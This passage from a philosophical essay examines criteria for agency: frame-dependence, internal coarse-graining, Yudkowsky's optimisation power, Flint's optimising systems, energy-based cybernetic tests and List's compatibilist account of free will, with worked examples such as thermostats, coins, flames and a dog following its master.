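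Kagan and colleagues object that dependence on a frame makes agency a feature of the observer's perspective. The objection has some force, but such dependence is not always so damaging. A passenger's speed depends on whether an observer measures it relative to the train or the track, yet speed is still a physical quantity because exact rules convert one measurement into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules. They say that they have not yet precisely defined a frame or formally proved their claim, and that it is unclear how to defend one choice of frame over another.

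Abel and colleagues also generalise from many systems to all of them. They claim that nearly all systems have several plausible boundaries and that some causal systems contain an agent under one choice of variables but not under another. These claims do not show that the verdict changes with the frame for every system. A falling stone might fail the test for agency in every frame that anyone has reason to use, and its lack of agency would then depend on the frame only in a very weak sense. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. That principle would favour describing the stone by its law of motion.

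### A difference inside the system

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a difference that does not depend on the observer. They require a loop in which the system compresses its own microscopic states into a few large-scale variables (*internal coarse-graining*), and those variables then limit what the microscopic parts do (*downward causation*). They mean downward causation in a weak sense that does not break any physical law.

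Besides having the loop, an agent must produce its own organisation instead of receiving it from a designer. Horibe and Suzuki call this *teleological self-organisation* and contrast it with *structural* self-organisation, in which patterns emerge under external constraints. The table shows how they apply these conditions. A Braitenberg vehicle is a simple robot whose sensors drive its motors directly, so it may seem to seek or avoid light.

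| System | Compresses its own states? | Do these constrain its parts? | Source of its organisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | – | Not an agent |
| Braitenberg vehicle | No | No | – | Not an agent |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | – | Not an agent |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Its designers' objective | Not an agent |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Maintaining its metabolism | Minimal agent |
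| Human | Yes | Yes | Metabolism and long-term commitments | Fullest agent |

These verdicts mostly match ordinary judgements, but the first condition is hard to apply consistently. The angle of the governor's arms is a single number that summarises the motion of a flywheel's countless atoms. Horibe and Suzuki deny that this is coarse-graining, because the arms respond to direct physical coupling and do not compress information. But chemical signals in a bacterium are also physical couplings. Even the position and orientation of a solid stone almost completely determine where its atoms are. Horibe and Suzuki need a further reason not to count these variables as coarse-graining.

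The evidence for the bacterium's self-generated organisation has a different weakness. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, apparently because oxygen has usually run out soon after warming. When experimenters reversed this relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the constraint belongs to the bacterium's organisation and not to passive physics. But the change occurred in the population over generations, as with the thermostat and its designers in Kenton and colleagues' analysis. If natural selection can shape an organisation that still counts as the bacterium's own, it is unclear why training must make a program's organisation external.

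Horibe and Suzuki also look for a gap between a system's own dynamics and any fixed model an observer has of it. They expect a bacterium to reorganise itself in ways that no fixed model captures. But a model of a system's whole policy can include how it reorganises, just as the swap after ten bad minutes was part of the adapting thermostat's policy from the start. They accept that an observer could in theory build such a model, and say that the gap concerns how a system came to be organised rather than how well someone predicts it. They also acknowledge that the measures they propose for detecting the loop are still external.

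The most promising part of their account is self-maintenance. A bacterium soon falls apart if it stops processing energy, while a stone persists without doing anything. This physical difference does not depend on anyone's interpretation. But self-maintenance cannot be all there is to agency, because a candle flame also keeps itself going by melting its wax and drawing in air.

### Limiting the interpretations

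The trivial interpretations all exploit some freedom that the observer has, so an obvious remedy is to remove that freedom. One option is to let the observer attribute only beliefs about the system's real surroundings. This excludes the imaginary stone and the threat of doom, but not the doorstop, because the unchanging belief attributed to it is about a real door and is true.

Requiring beliefs to change with the system's state excludes the doorstop, but it may not exclude the falling stone. The stone's sideways speed depends on the wind it has fallen through, so an observer could treat that speed as a belief about the wind. The stone does not use this "belief" to achieve anything, whereas a thermostat's state determines whether it heats the room. A useful limit would therefore require that beliefs change with the surroundings and that the resulting actions serve the goal. The second requirement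 is circular if the observer can choose any goal, because the stone's drift serves the goal of drifting with the wind.

Limiting the length of the interpretation works better. A goal and a set of beliefs would count only if they predicted a system's behaviour more briefly than the best description without them. The doom environment can never meet this condition, because it contains the behaviour it is supposed to explain. "Drift with the wind" fails because it only restates a physical rule, and least action is at best as short as Newton's law. Agency still depends on the observer, because the comparison depends on the language used to measure length, but only a very contrived language would make a goal the shortest account of a falling stone.

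The same limit explains why errors seem to reveal a purpose in some systems and not in others. An observer could say that a compass needle wants to point north and that a nearby magnet deceives it, but "it lines up with the magnetic field around it" describes the needle with or without the magnet, and in fewer words. If someone holds a candle to a thermostat in a cold room, the heater turns off, and an observer could naturally say that the thermostat "wrongly believes that the room is warm". "It responds to the temperature at its sensor" is about as short, so the thermostat remains a borderline case. When a false road sign sends a driver the wrong way, nobody has a comparably short physical rule that predicts both the wrong turn and what the driver does after looking at a map.

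## Optimisation as the dividing line

Some writers on agent foundations propose that an agent is a system that pushes the world into states that would otherwise be unlikely. They therefore test for agency by examining the results of a system's behaviour rather than each separate action. For example, a driver who follows a false road sign usually still gets home. Nobody could have predicted her route, but anyone who knew her could have predicted where she would end up, and a car rolling along by itself would almost never have stopped in her drive.

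### Bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put a number on this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it reached. *Optimisation power* is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all outcomes).

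If some outcomes are more likely than others, the observer adds up the probabilities they would have without any optimisation, instead of counting them.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Reaching the best one scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. Reaching the second best scores 9 bits, the 512th scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Each additional bit halves the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

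A random draw also reaches the best outcome once in 1,024 tries, so a single score of 10 bits could be luck. Because scores are never negative, even pure chance has an average above zero. Averaging over every rank r from 1 to 1,024 gives

(1/1,024) · Σ log₂(1,024/r) ≈ 1.44 bits.

Repeated trials distinguish optimisation from luck. Chance produces the best outcome three times in a row about once in a billion attempts. Even a system that is far from perfect can stand out from chance, because fewer than one in a thousand sets of 100 random draws have an average score of 2 bits or more.

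A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that scores from independent tasks add up, so a machine that solves puzzles seems to become more powerful each time someone hands it another puzzle. The commenter suggested calling this total the pressure the machine has exerted, and measuring its power by its expected score per run.

The observer must also fix the preference ordering before seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so someone who sees the result first can claim that the coin preferred exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky addresses this with a compression test like Dennett's. The coin fails the test because describing its supposed preference takes as many bits as listing the tosses.

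Yudkowsky uses this test to decide when to take the intentional stance, and accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind, like Nozick's Martians, might never need to take it towards humans. In his proposal, the number of bits measures how much a system achieves relative to a given goal, but whether the system has a goal at all still depends on comparing descriptions.

An example in the comments shows how little one can infer from the number of bits alone. A program has to output 10 million bits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Producing a pleasant song as a sound file of the same length is much harder, yet it scores less because many more files would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who immediately thinks of a short program for it, and that a mind limited to random guesses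 would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of the number as a measure of how small the target is. But a broken wire stuck at one voltage would also score 9,999,999 bits despite having no purpose, so the comparison of descriptions is needed to exclude it.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and searches the universe to confirm it is gone.

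A high score is not always evidence for an optimiser, either. If any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer must compare how probable the actual outcome is under each hypothesis, and the score gives only the probability that chance would do at least as well.

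### Unlikely compared with what

The measure depends on the baseline chosen for what would have happened otherwise. If a room three metres high is divided into 1,024 equal layers, a grain of sand on the floor lies in the lowest one. If the baseline treats all layers as equally likely, the grain scores 10 bits for the goal of being as low as possible. An observer who includes gravity in the baseline expects to find the grain on the floor, so it scores 0.

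The baseline should clearly include gravity, but if it includes all of physics, it also includes what happens in people's brains. An observer who could work out the consequences of all that physics would expect the driver to arrive home, so the driver would score 0 as well. The baseline has to keep gravity but leave out the driver's contribution. An obvious way to do this is to ask what would have happened if the system being scored had not existed, or had behaved at random.

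Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argues that a system can reliably produce an outcome without optimising for it. Water in a bottle with no lid will probably evaporate or spill. A lid makes the water much more likely to stay inside, so the lid would count as optimising for that outcome if making it more likely were enough. Filan says that the lid is not optimising anything, because it is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in.

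Filan concedes that the lid is not a strong counterexample to Yudkowsky, since "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. He is uneasy about relying on this, because a system could fall short of its goal in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, but it should still count as an optimiser.

His second example is his own liver, which has no such simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so the liver makes his bank balance far higher. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do to raise the balance much further. This test therefore gives the absurd result that the liver is close to a perfect optimiser of his bank balance.

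A commenter proposed that the liver is better described as optimising health than the bank balance, because it affects the bank balance only through health. The commenter also recognised that this reasoning needs a penalty for complicated goals. Otherwise, the best description of anything is that it optimises for exactly the physical effects it has. Such a goal resembles the reward that Armstrong and Mindermann tailor to a given policy.

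The test can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a type of thought experiment from the debate about moral responsibility. A similar case would be a gardener who keeps a greenhouse at 20° by opening and closing its vents, while an automatic system would take over if he stopped. The greenhouse would have been just as warm without him, but he is still trying to keep it warm and succeeding.

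### Basins and disturbances

Filan's liver and lid are both parts of larger systems. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids asking which part does the optimising and looks at the whole. An *optimising system* meets three conditions:

- It tends towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*.
- It does so from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*.
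- It keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer that calculates the square root of 2. It begins with an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

The estimate of the square root of 2 starts at 1, moves to 1.004, and eventually settles at 1.41421. If someone changes the stored number to 3 mid-calculation, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate still settles at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

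The basin is smaller than Flint says, since he describes it as every number that the computer can store. Starting at −1 leads to −1.41421, and starting at 0 leaves the estimate at 0. Starting at 30 overshoots to about −78, then to about 1,800, and the estimates keep growing. The example still fits his general claim that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer reaches its target.

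The table shows how Flint classifies four physical systems.

| System | Target set | After a disturbance | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | It rolls to the bottom again | Yes, a weak one |
| Satellite in orbit | None | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| Capped bottle of water | Water inside, the same as the basin | A molecule placed outside does not return | No |
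| Tree in fertile soil | Any fully grown tree | It keeps growing, even from a stump | Yes |

Flint later gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a loop into which a system stably settles, which would make the satellite an optimising system. But the table's classification of it as non-optimising is correct, because nothing returns the satellite to its old orbit after a disturbance.

The capped bottle is not an optimising system because its target set is no smaller than its basin, so the water only stays where it already was. For the same reason, Dennett's lectern and a rock on a beach are not optimising systems. Flint also refuses to say whether the liver is an optimiser. He counts a person earning money, together with the economy, as an optimising system, but he thinks asking whether the person's liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

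Disturbances also limit the observer's freedom to invent goals. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on agent foundations, notes that someone could always claim that a system was optimising for exactly the path it took. Billiard balls rolling around a table eventually stop in some arrangement, but that arrangement is not a target, because they would stop in a different one if a player moved a ball while they were rolling. Flint's observer can find the target by disturbing the system and seeing which outcome stays the same, without the order of preference that Yudkowsky needs in advance.

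This does not exclude the falling stone. Let the target set be all positions on the ground in a flat field, and the basin all positions in the air above it. The stone reaches the ground from any starting point in the basin, even if someone bats it sideways or back up, so it is as much an optimising system as the ball in the valley.

The robot that turns at walls also counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition. Suppose it always turns right and is in an empty room of 10 by 10 cells. From any starting point it soon meets a wall and then circles the edge of the room, and if someone carries it back to the middle, it returns to the edge. Its target set is therefore the 36 edge cells out of 100, which is a strange result for a machine that seems to avoid walls. Flint does not say how small a target set has to be. Yudkowsky's measure gives only about 1.5 bits for reaching the edge,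 although the robot does so on every run.

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A robot tasked with getting a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over a barrier that would stop a ball rolling on its own. The system with the robot is a stronger optimising system because it copes with more kinds of disturbance. It is also easier to break, since a single wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable it. A commenter on Filan's post had made a similar comparison between an ordinary bottle cap and a superintelligent one with manufacturing arms. Both stay on the bottle, but the second does so even when people try hard to remove it.

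### Four followers and a ball in a bowl

Adding a condition about energy might exclude the ball and the stone. In the discussion of *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, the commenter who defended the purposeful tornado listed a bumper sticker that follows its car, iron filings that follow a magnet, objects near a planet that follow the planet, and a dog that follows its master. The commenter drew the line between the last two, because a dog uses energy to keep up with its master, while people use none to stay near the Earth's surface.

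A ball in a bowl shows the difference more exactly. Pushing a 100-gram ball 10 centimetres up the side gives it about 0.1 joules, and the ball uses that energy to roll back. But when the dog's master walks on, his steps give the dog no energy, so the dog has to use its own to follow him.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, draws a similar distinction. It calls behaviour *active* if the object is the source of the energy in its reaction. The object may use energy that it received earlier and stored, but the input must not power the output directly. The allowance for stored energy is necessary because the dog's energy came from its food, which its master may have provided. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule sets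 millions of people in motion.

But stones can store energy too. A one-kilogram stone on a ledge 10 metres up releases about 100 joules when it falls, and a light nudge may be enough to start it. The nudge doesn't supply that energy, just as the whisper doesn't supply the crowd's.

The condition works better if the system must supply the energy for every correction, not just one. Once the stone has fallen, someone has to supply another 100 joules to lift it before it can fall again. The dog can keep catching up with its master all afternoon using its own energy. This version excludes the stone on the ledge, the ball and the first three followers.

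A thermostat with a gas heater still counts as an optimising system that powers its own corrections. When someone opens a window, the heater burns more gas and brings the room back to the set temperature, and it can keep doing this until the gas runs out. People disagree about whether thermostats are agents, so a defender of the criterion could accept this result. A candle flame is harder to accept. If a draught bends the flame, it straightens afterwards because heat from the burning wax makes the air around it rise. It recovers in this way from any draught too weak to blow it out. The flame therefore meets the same criterion, but hardly anyone thinks that flames have purposes.

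The defender could add that the system must use more energy when the disturbance is larger, as the dog does when its master starts to run. This requirement may exclude the flame, which burns wax whether or not there is a draught, but the thermostat still meets it because its heater runs longer on colder days.

Energy also seems to be the wrong criterion. A sailor can cross a sea to a chosen harbour almost entirely on energy from the wind, which also moves a drifting raft. Her steering makes the crossing purposeful, and it takes very little energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, another text from the history of cybernetics, calls considerations of energy "immaterial" and emphasises information travelling around a closed circuit instead.

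*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1950 example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. In either case, the car is a pursuer because its direction depends on the man's. If the steering jammed, the engine would still burn fuel, but the car would miss the man as soon as he stepped aside.

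That explains the four followers without mentioning energy, but it doesn't distinguish agents from rule-followers, because a thermostat's output depends on the temperature in the same way. It doesn't clearly exclude the filings either, since their direction depends on where the magnet is. A barrier like the one in Flint's valley distinguishes the filings from the dog more convincingly. Filings blocked by a sheet of card press against it, whereas a dog fenced off from its master may run to a gate at the far end, even though this takes it further from him at first.

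### Agents within a wider class

Requiring optimisation excludes dice and other random processes, as long as the observer fixes the goal beforehand and watches enough trials. It also excludes some purposeful behaviour, such as perfect play in ordinary matching pennies, which wins no more often than coin flips would.

The optimisation criterion does not exclude systems just because they follow rules. The thermostat, the right-turning robot and the chess program all steer towards a target by following rules. Among deterministic physical systems, the criterion excludes satellites, billiard balls and anything that merely stays put, but not the ball in the valley, the falling stone or the flame.

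*Defining optimization* accepts this. It says that there is no agreed formal definition of an optimising system, counts simple systems that settle into a fixed state as "boring" optimisers, and treats agents as a more interesting subclass. *Optimizer*, a companion page, also calls agents a type of optimiser, but adds "assuming they are successful". A system can have goals but bring about nothing it wants. A prisoner may spend years trying to escape from a secure cell without making escape any more likely, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a brilliant AI with sensors but no means of affecting anything outside itself. If these are agents, then some agents are not optimisers, unless optimisers include systems that *would* steer the world in other circumstances.

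Success can also have little to do with a system's abilities. Another commenter compared Einstein with a fool who has learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can now reach far more of the outcomes he wants, but nobody would call him the more capable thinker.

Flint cautiously suggests using *retargetability* to pick out the agents within this wider class. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot in the valley carry the ball to the top instead. No such change would send a ball without a robot to a different place, and a tree would need the same genetic change in all its cells to grow leaves of another shape.

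Retargetability excludes the falling stone and the flame, but it includes machines that few people consider agents. One example is Cornelis Drebbel's furnace, which a writer in 1624 described as able to keep a fire at any heat its user wanted. If "microscopic" means small compared with the whole system, a railway wagon rolling down a track is also retargetable, since moving a set of points by a few centimetres sends it to another siding.

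A review of Flint's essay proposes that "agency = optimization + learning". On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The review adds learning because optimisation alone also covers bacteria that spread infection and a warming climate. Requiring learning would exclude the flame and the wagon, and probably Drebbel's furnace. But this is close to Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent adapt, and it has the same problem, that learning may be just another fixed rule.

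Filan would look for the answer inside the system. In a later review of his own post, he calls agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", and says that as far as he knows, nobody has found a definition of optimisation that would let people check for it by examining those workings. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a more recent forum exchange, still describes the problem as an open research question. It gives the rough answer that a system is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting points and despite different obstacles. This criterion ranks the dog above the thermostat and the thermostat above the ball, but it doesn't set a threshold for agency.

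## Compatibilist freedom as the dividing line

A dog that comes to a fence can look for a gate or lie down and wait, but a ball that comes to a barrier can only rest against it. This suggests that agents are the systems that could have done something else. In a deterministic world, however, the exact state of the dog and its surroundings allows only one next move, so the dog seems to have no more alternatives than the ball. Philosophers have mostly discussed this conflict between determinism and the ability to do otherwise as a problem about free will, and compatibilists think they can resolve it. If they can, the freedom to do otherwise might also distinguish agents from stones and dice.

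### As fixed as a stone or as random as a die

The best-known argument against compatibilism is the *consequence argument*. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody controls those, so it seems that nobody controls what follows from them. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out a formal version by Peter van Inwagen.

Suppose that a driver turned left at a junction yesterday. Let Q be the statement that she did, P a complete description of the world before there were any people, and L the laws of nature. Np means "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about it". The argument uses two rules:

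- Rule Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- Rule Beta: if Np and N(if p then q), then Nq.

It then runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, then Q is true (determinism).
2. So necessarily, if P, then (if L then Q).
3. So N(if P, then (if L then Q)), by Rule Alpha.
4. NP: nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. So N(if L then Q), by Rule Beta.
6. NL: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
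7. So NQ, by Rule Beta: nobody ever had a choice about whether the driver turned left.

Compatibilists disagree about where this argument goes wrong. Some reject step 4, saying that the driver could have turned right and that the distant past would then have been different. They don't mean that she could have changed the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of someone who says he would be a lot richer if he were dancing on the French Riviera right now. Dancing there wouldn't make him rich, but he would have needed more money beforehand to get there. David Lewis and others treat the laws in step 6 in a similar way. Cyr and Gilley think both replies have a drawback, because the past and the laws do seem to limit what anyone can do now.

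Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Rule Beta, which we can illustrate with a coin that stays in its owner's pocket all day. The owner could have tossed the coin but could not have made it land heads, so arguably had no choice about its not landing heads. The same goes for tails. The two rules then imply that the owner had no choice about its landing neither way. But the owner did have a choice about that, because a toss would have made the coin land one way or the other. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response.

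Other compatibilists accept that determinism rules out alternatives but deny that freedom requires them. They often rely on an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides to shoot Smith and does so. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black would have manipulated him into shooting if Jones had shown any sign of wavering, but Black never needs to intervene. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he did it for his own reasons and seems responsible for it.

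Giving up determinism does not obviously restore control. Suppose the driver's character, reasons and whole history leave open which way she turns. According to the *luck objection*, nothing about her then explains why she turns left rather than right, so the difference seems to be luck. Together, the two arguments suggest that people have no more control over what they do than a falling stone does if determinism is true, and no more than a die does if it is false.

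Both arguments are about freedom. They undermine agency only with a further assumption, such as that an agent must have alternatives, or that it must be the *ultimate* source of its actions, so that nothing both outside it and before it was enough to bring them about. Even if the driver had no choice about turning left, she may have done so because she wanted to get home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts picking up a cup of coffee with the beating of one's heart. The contrast still holds in a deterministic world, because whether someone picks up the cup depends on her wanting coffee, while her heartbeat doesn't depend on what she wants.

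### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the requirement of alternatives and still defends compatibilism. On his definition, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency*: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
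3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. List gives the example of raising his arm in a committee vote. If he had not intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had had the same intention in a slightly different room, it would still have gone up. The exact state of his neurons usually does not meet the first condition. If a few neurons had fired a moment later, that exact state would have been different, but he would still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm.

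List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them. This is close to Dennett's view, but Dennett defines an intentional system by the success of the intentional stance, while List treats that success only as evidence. He compares it to a driving licence, which is good evidence of the ability to drive but is not the ability itself. List can therefore say that a system is an agent even if nobody has taken the intentional stance towards it.

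List also rejects the idea that free choices must be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know what he likes, but he still makes a choice each time.

### Exact states and coarse descriptions

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) explains how an agent can have alternatives in a deterministic world. List argues that the consequence argument assumes that if only one future is *physically* possible, then only one action is possible *for the agent*, and that determinism doesn't imply this. A small model shows how this assumption can fail.

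Suppose that Ann is in her kitchen, wants a hot drink and likes both tea and coffee. Call this description A. It says nothing about single atoms, so many exact physical states fit it. Take two of them, a1 and a2. The laws of physics are deterministic and turn each exact state into exactly one later state:

a1 → b, in which Ann makes tea

a2 → c, in which Ann makes coffee.

Let B and C be the coarse descriptions "Ann makes tea" and "Ann makes coffee". An exact state always fixes the coarse description, so what Ann is doing cannot differ without some physical difference. But different exact states can fit the same coarse description, as a1 and a2 both fit A. Two histories are therefore possible at the coarse level, A → B and A → C, which start the same and then split.

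List calls an action *agentially possible* at a given time if it occurs in some coarse history that matches the actual coarse history up to that time. Tea and coffee are both agentially possible for Ann, even if her exact state is a1 and only tea is physically possible.

On List's account, the coarse description must come from the best available theory of human behaviour, which he thinks is some version of decision theory with a realistic psychology. He supports this with the linguist Angelika Kratzer's view that "can" always means "can, in view of certain facts". A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of all the physical facts.

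Cyr and Gilley object that if Ann's exact state was a1, coffee was never really available to her. They compare List's model to a video game in which the player seems able to reach either of two later situations. Either of two strings of code could have produced the current situation, but each string leads to only one of the later ones. A player who discovered which string was running would conclude that there had never been an alternative. In their view, List's possibilities reflect only what the coarse description leaves out. Treating coffee as a real alternative means ignoring that the state was a1, so List too has to give up the fixed past or the fixed laws.

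Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, also argues against the model, using a probabilistic argument that physical determinism rules out alternatives at List's level. By contrast, List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent chance*, argue that chance at a coarse level above deterministic physics can be objective, not just a measure of ignorance.

Cyr and Gilley are right that List's "can" leaves out part of the past. List could reply that questions about what people can do always do this. Ann's behaviour cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect her to make the same drink. What separates agents from other systems does not depend on who is right.

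### The coin has alternatives too

The same model fits a tossed coin. Suppose that someone flips a coin from heads, so that it spins 20 times a second and leaves the hand upwards at about 2 metres per second. With gravity at 10 m/s² and no air resistance, a coin with an upward speed of v returns to the hand after v/5 seconds. At exactly 2 m/s, that gives

20 · 2/5 = 8 turns,

and the coin comes down heads. At 2.125 m/s it makes 8.5 turns and comes down tails. Both speeds fit the coarse description "about 2 metres per second". If a1 is the slower toss and a2 the faster one, then a1 leads to heads, a2 leads to tails, and the coarse description leaves both open.

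If coarse alternatives are real, both Ann and the coin have them. If they only reflect missing information, then in a deterministic world neither has any. Either way, having alternatives does not distinguish agents from random processes.

List accepts that his model also produces chance. In The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he compares free will to the weather, markets and other phenomena that emerge from physics. The comparison helps show that something can be real without appearing in fundamental physics. But the weather, which isn't an agent, also has more than one possible future when described at the level of detail forecasters use.

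Even a stone has alternatives if we describe its motion loosely enough. If we know only that it was thrown upwards at about 10 metres per second, it may land after 1.9 seconds (if its speed was 9.5 metres per second) or after 2.1 seconds (if it was 10.5). Alternatives may not be necessary for agency either. If Frankfurt is right about Jones, then Jones acted even though he could not have done otherwise.

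### What goals and control add

List can exclude the coin because it does not meet his first condition, intentional agency. Describing the coin in terms of beliefs and desires explains nothing that its speed and spin do not. He argues that intentional agents also have alternatives, because explaining an action by its reasons assumes that the agent had several options, evaluated them in light of a goal and chose one. The second condition, having alternatives, then adds no separate test. The line between Ann and the coin depends on whether goals explain what they do, which is already the test in Dennett's account.

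Cyr and Gilley report that the philosopher Scott Sehon goes further, equating free actions with goal-directed ones and holding that both come in degrees. On his account, an observer looks for the explanation that makes the agent most rational, judging rationality by how well the behaviour serves the goal and how valuable the goal is. Someone who equates freedom with goal-directedness cannot use freedom as independent evidence that a system has goals.

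List attributes free will to a system only if treating it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. He thinks the thermostat and the chess computer both fail this test. He argues that we can describe the chess computer as a system that turns each position into the next by a fixed function. But a table of that function's values would need an entry for every legal position, and there are more than 10⁴⁰ of them. The short way to state the function is that the computer makes the move that scores best by its measure of success, and this description refers to the computer's goal. List mentions this possible reply in a footnote, but it seems to me stronger than he allows. It doesn't affect his verdict on the thermostat, because a table for the thermostat would have only a few entries.

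Causal control does distinguish the things an agent does from its other movements, such as raising an arm to vote from a twitch that lifts the same arm. It also requires a state that makes a difference to behaviour, which rules out some empty goals. Dennett's lectern supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but no part of it records that desire, so nobody can change the desire and check whether the lectern's behaviour changes. A thermostat does have such a state, since turning its dial from 20° to 17° can switch the heater off.

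Control is not enough without intentional agency, though. A lump of wax on one face of a coin also systematically affects how the coin lands, but few people would call the wax a desire to land heads.

The control condition also seems to conflict with the model of Ann's choice. If A already included an intention to make tea, and she controlled what she did, then A would lead to tea in all similar circumstances and leave nothing else open. The split must therefore come before she forms an intention. Her intention then controls which drink she makes, but her coarse state does not control which intention she forms, so the luck objection returns at that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against List with a more serious case, in which the same psychological state could lead a person to steal or not to steal, depending on its exact physical form.

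List replies by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it. Martin Luther supposedly said he could do no other when he refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church. In List's view, recanting was possible for Luther, but only standing firm fitted his beliefs and values. His choice was therefore not a fluke, even though his coarse state did not guarantee it.

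Suppose that 1,000 equally likely exact states fit Luther's coarse state, and that he stands firm in 999 of them. Recanting is still agentially possible, and his convictions explain why it is so unlikely. A loaded coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000 has the same probabilities, but Luther's would have changed if someone had convinced him that he was wrong, whereas arguments have no effect on a coin. List's reply works less well for Ann, who likes both drinks equally, because her reasons explain why she makes a hot drink but not why she makes tea.

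### Other meanings of "could have done otherwise"

Earlier compatibilists used a *conditional analysis*, where "Ann could have made coffee" means that she would have made coffee if she had wanted to. That can be true in a deterministic world, since it concerns a situation in which she had different wants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that most philosophers regard as decisive. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice of a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so the analysis implies that she could have done so, even though her condition made her unable to want to.

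Some recent compatibilists replace the conditional with a disposition that the agent keeps even when she isn't using it. Danielle lacks the disposition to pick up blond dogs, so this account correctly implies that she cannot pick one up. But List objects that a pianist who freezes at an audition may still have the general disposition to play the sonata, even though she cannot play it then.

Both readings exclude coins and stones, which do not want or try to do anything. But they do so only because an observer already knows which systems have wants. The readings describe what an agent could have done, so we have to identify the agents before we can use either reading.

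Christopher Taylor and Dennett suggest a broader sense of possibility, in which whether something could have happened depends on situations slightly different from the actual one as well as identical ones. In this sense, a golfer who just misses a short putt could have holed it, because he does so in most situations that differ only slightly. List considers this somewhat ad hoc, since it doesn't specify how much difference to allow. This sense of possibility also applies to the coin, which would have landed the other way if its speed had differed by an eighth of a metre per second.

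John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, located the alternatives in the chooser's own decision process. His theory of *simple deterministic free will* divides this process into two parts. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second decides which action is preferable and carries it out. Both parts can be deterministic. McCarthy suggested that people feel they have free will because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options but not yet chosen.

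Gigasquid's *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6* (2012) quotes McCarthy as saying that the simplest form of free will involves only one level of branching. A chess program, by contrast, considers a whole tree of moves and replies. In noughts and crosses with five empty squares, a player that looks one move ahead compares five moves, while one that follows every game to the end has up to 5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1 = 120 sequences to consider. Gigasquid tried to build a noughts-and-crosses program on McCarthy's principles.

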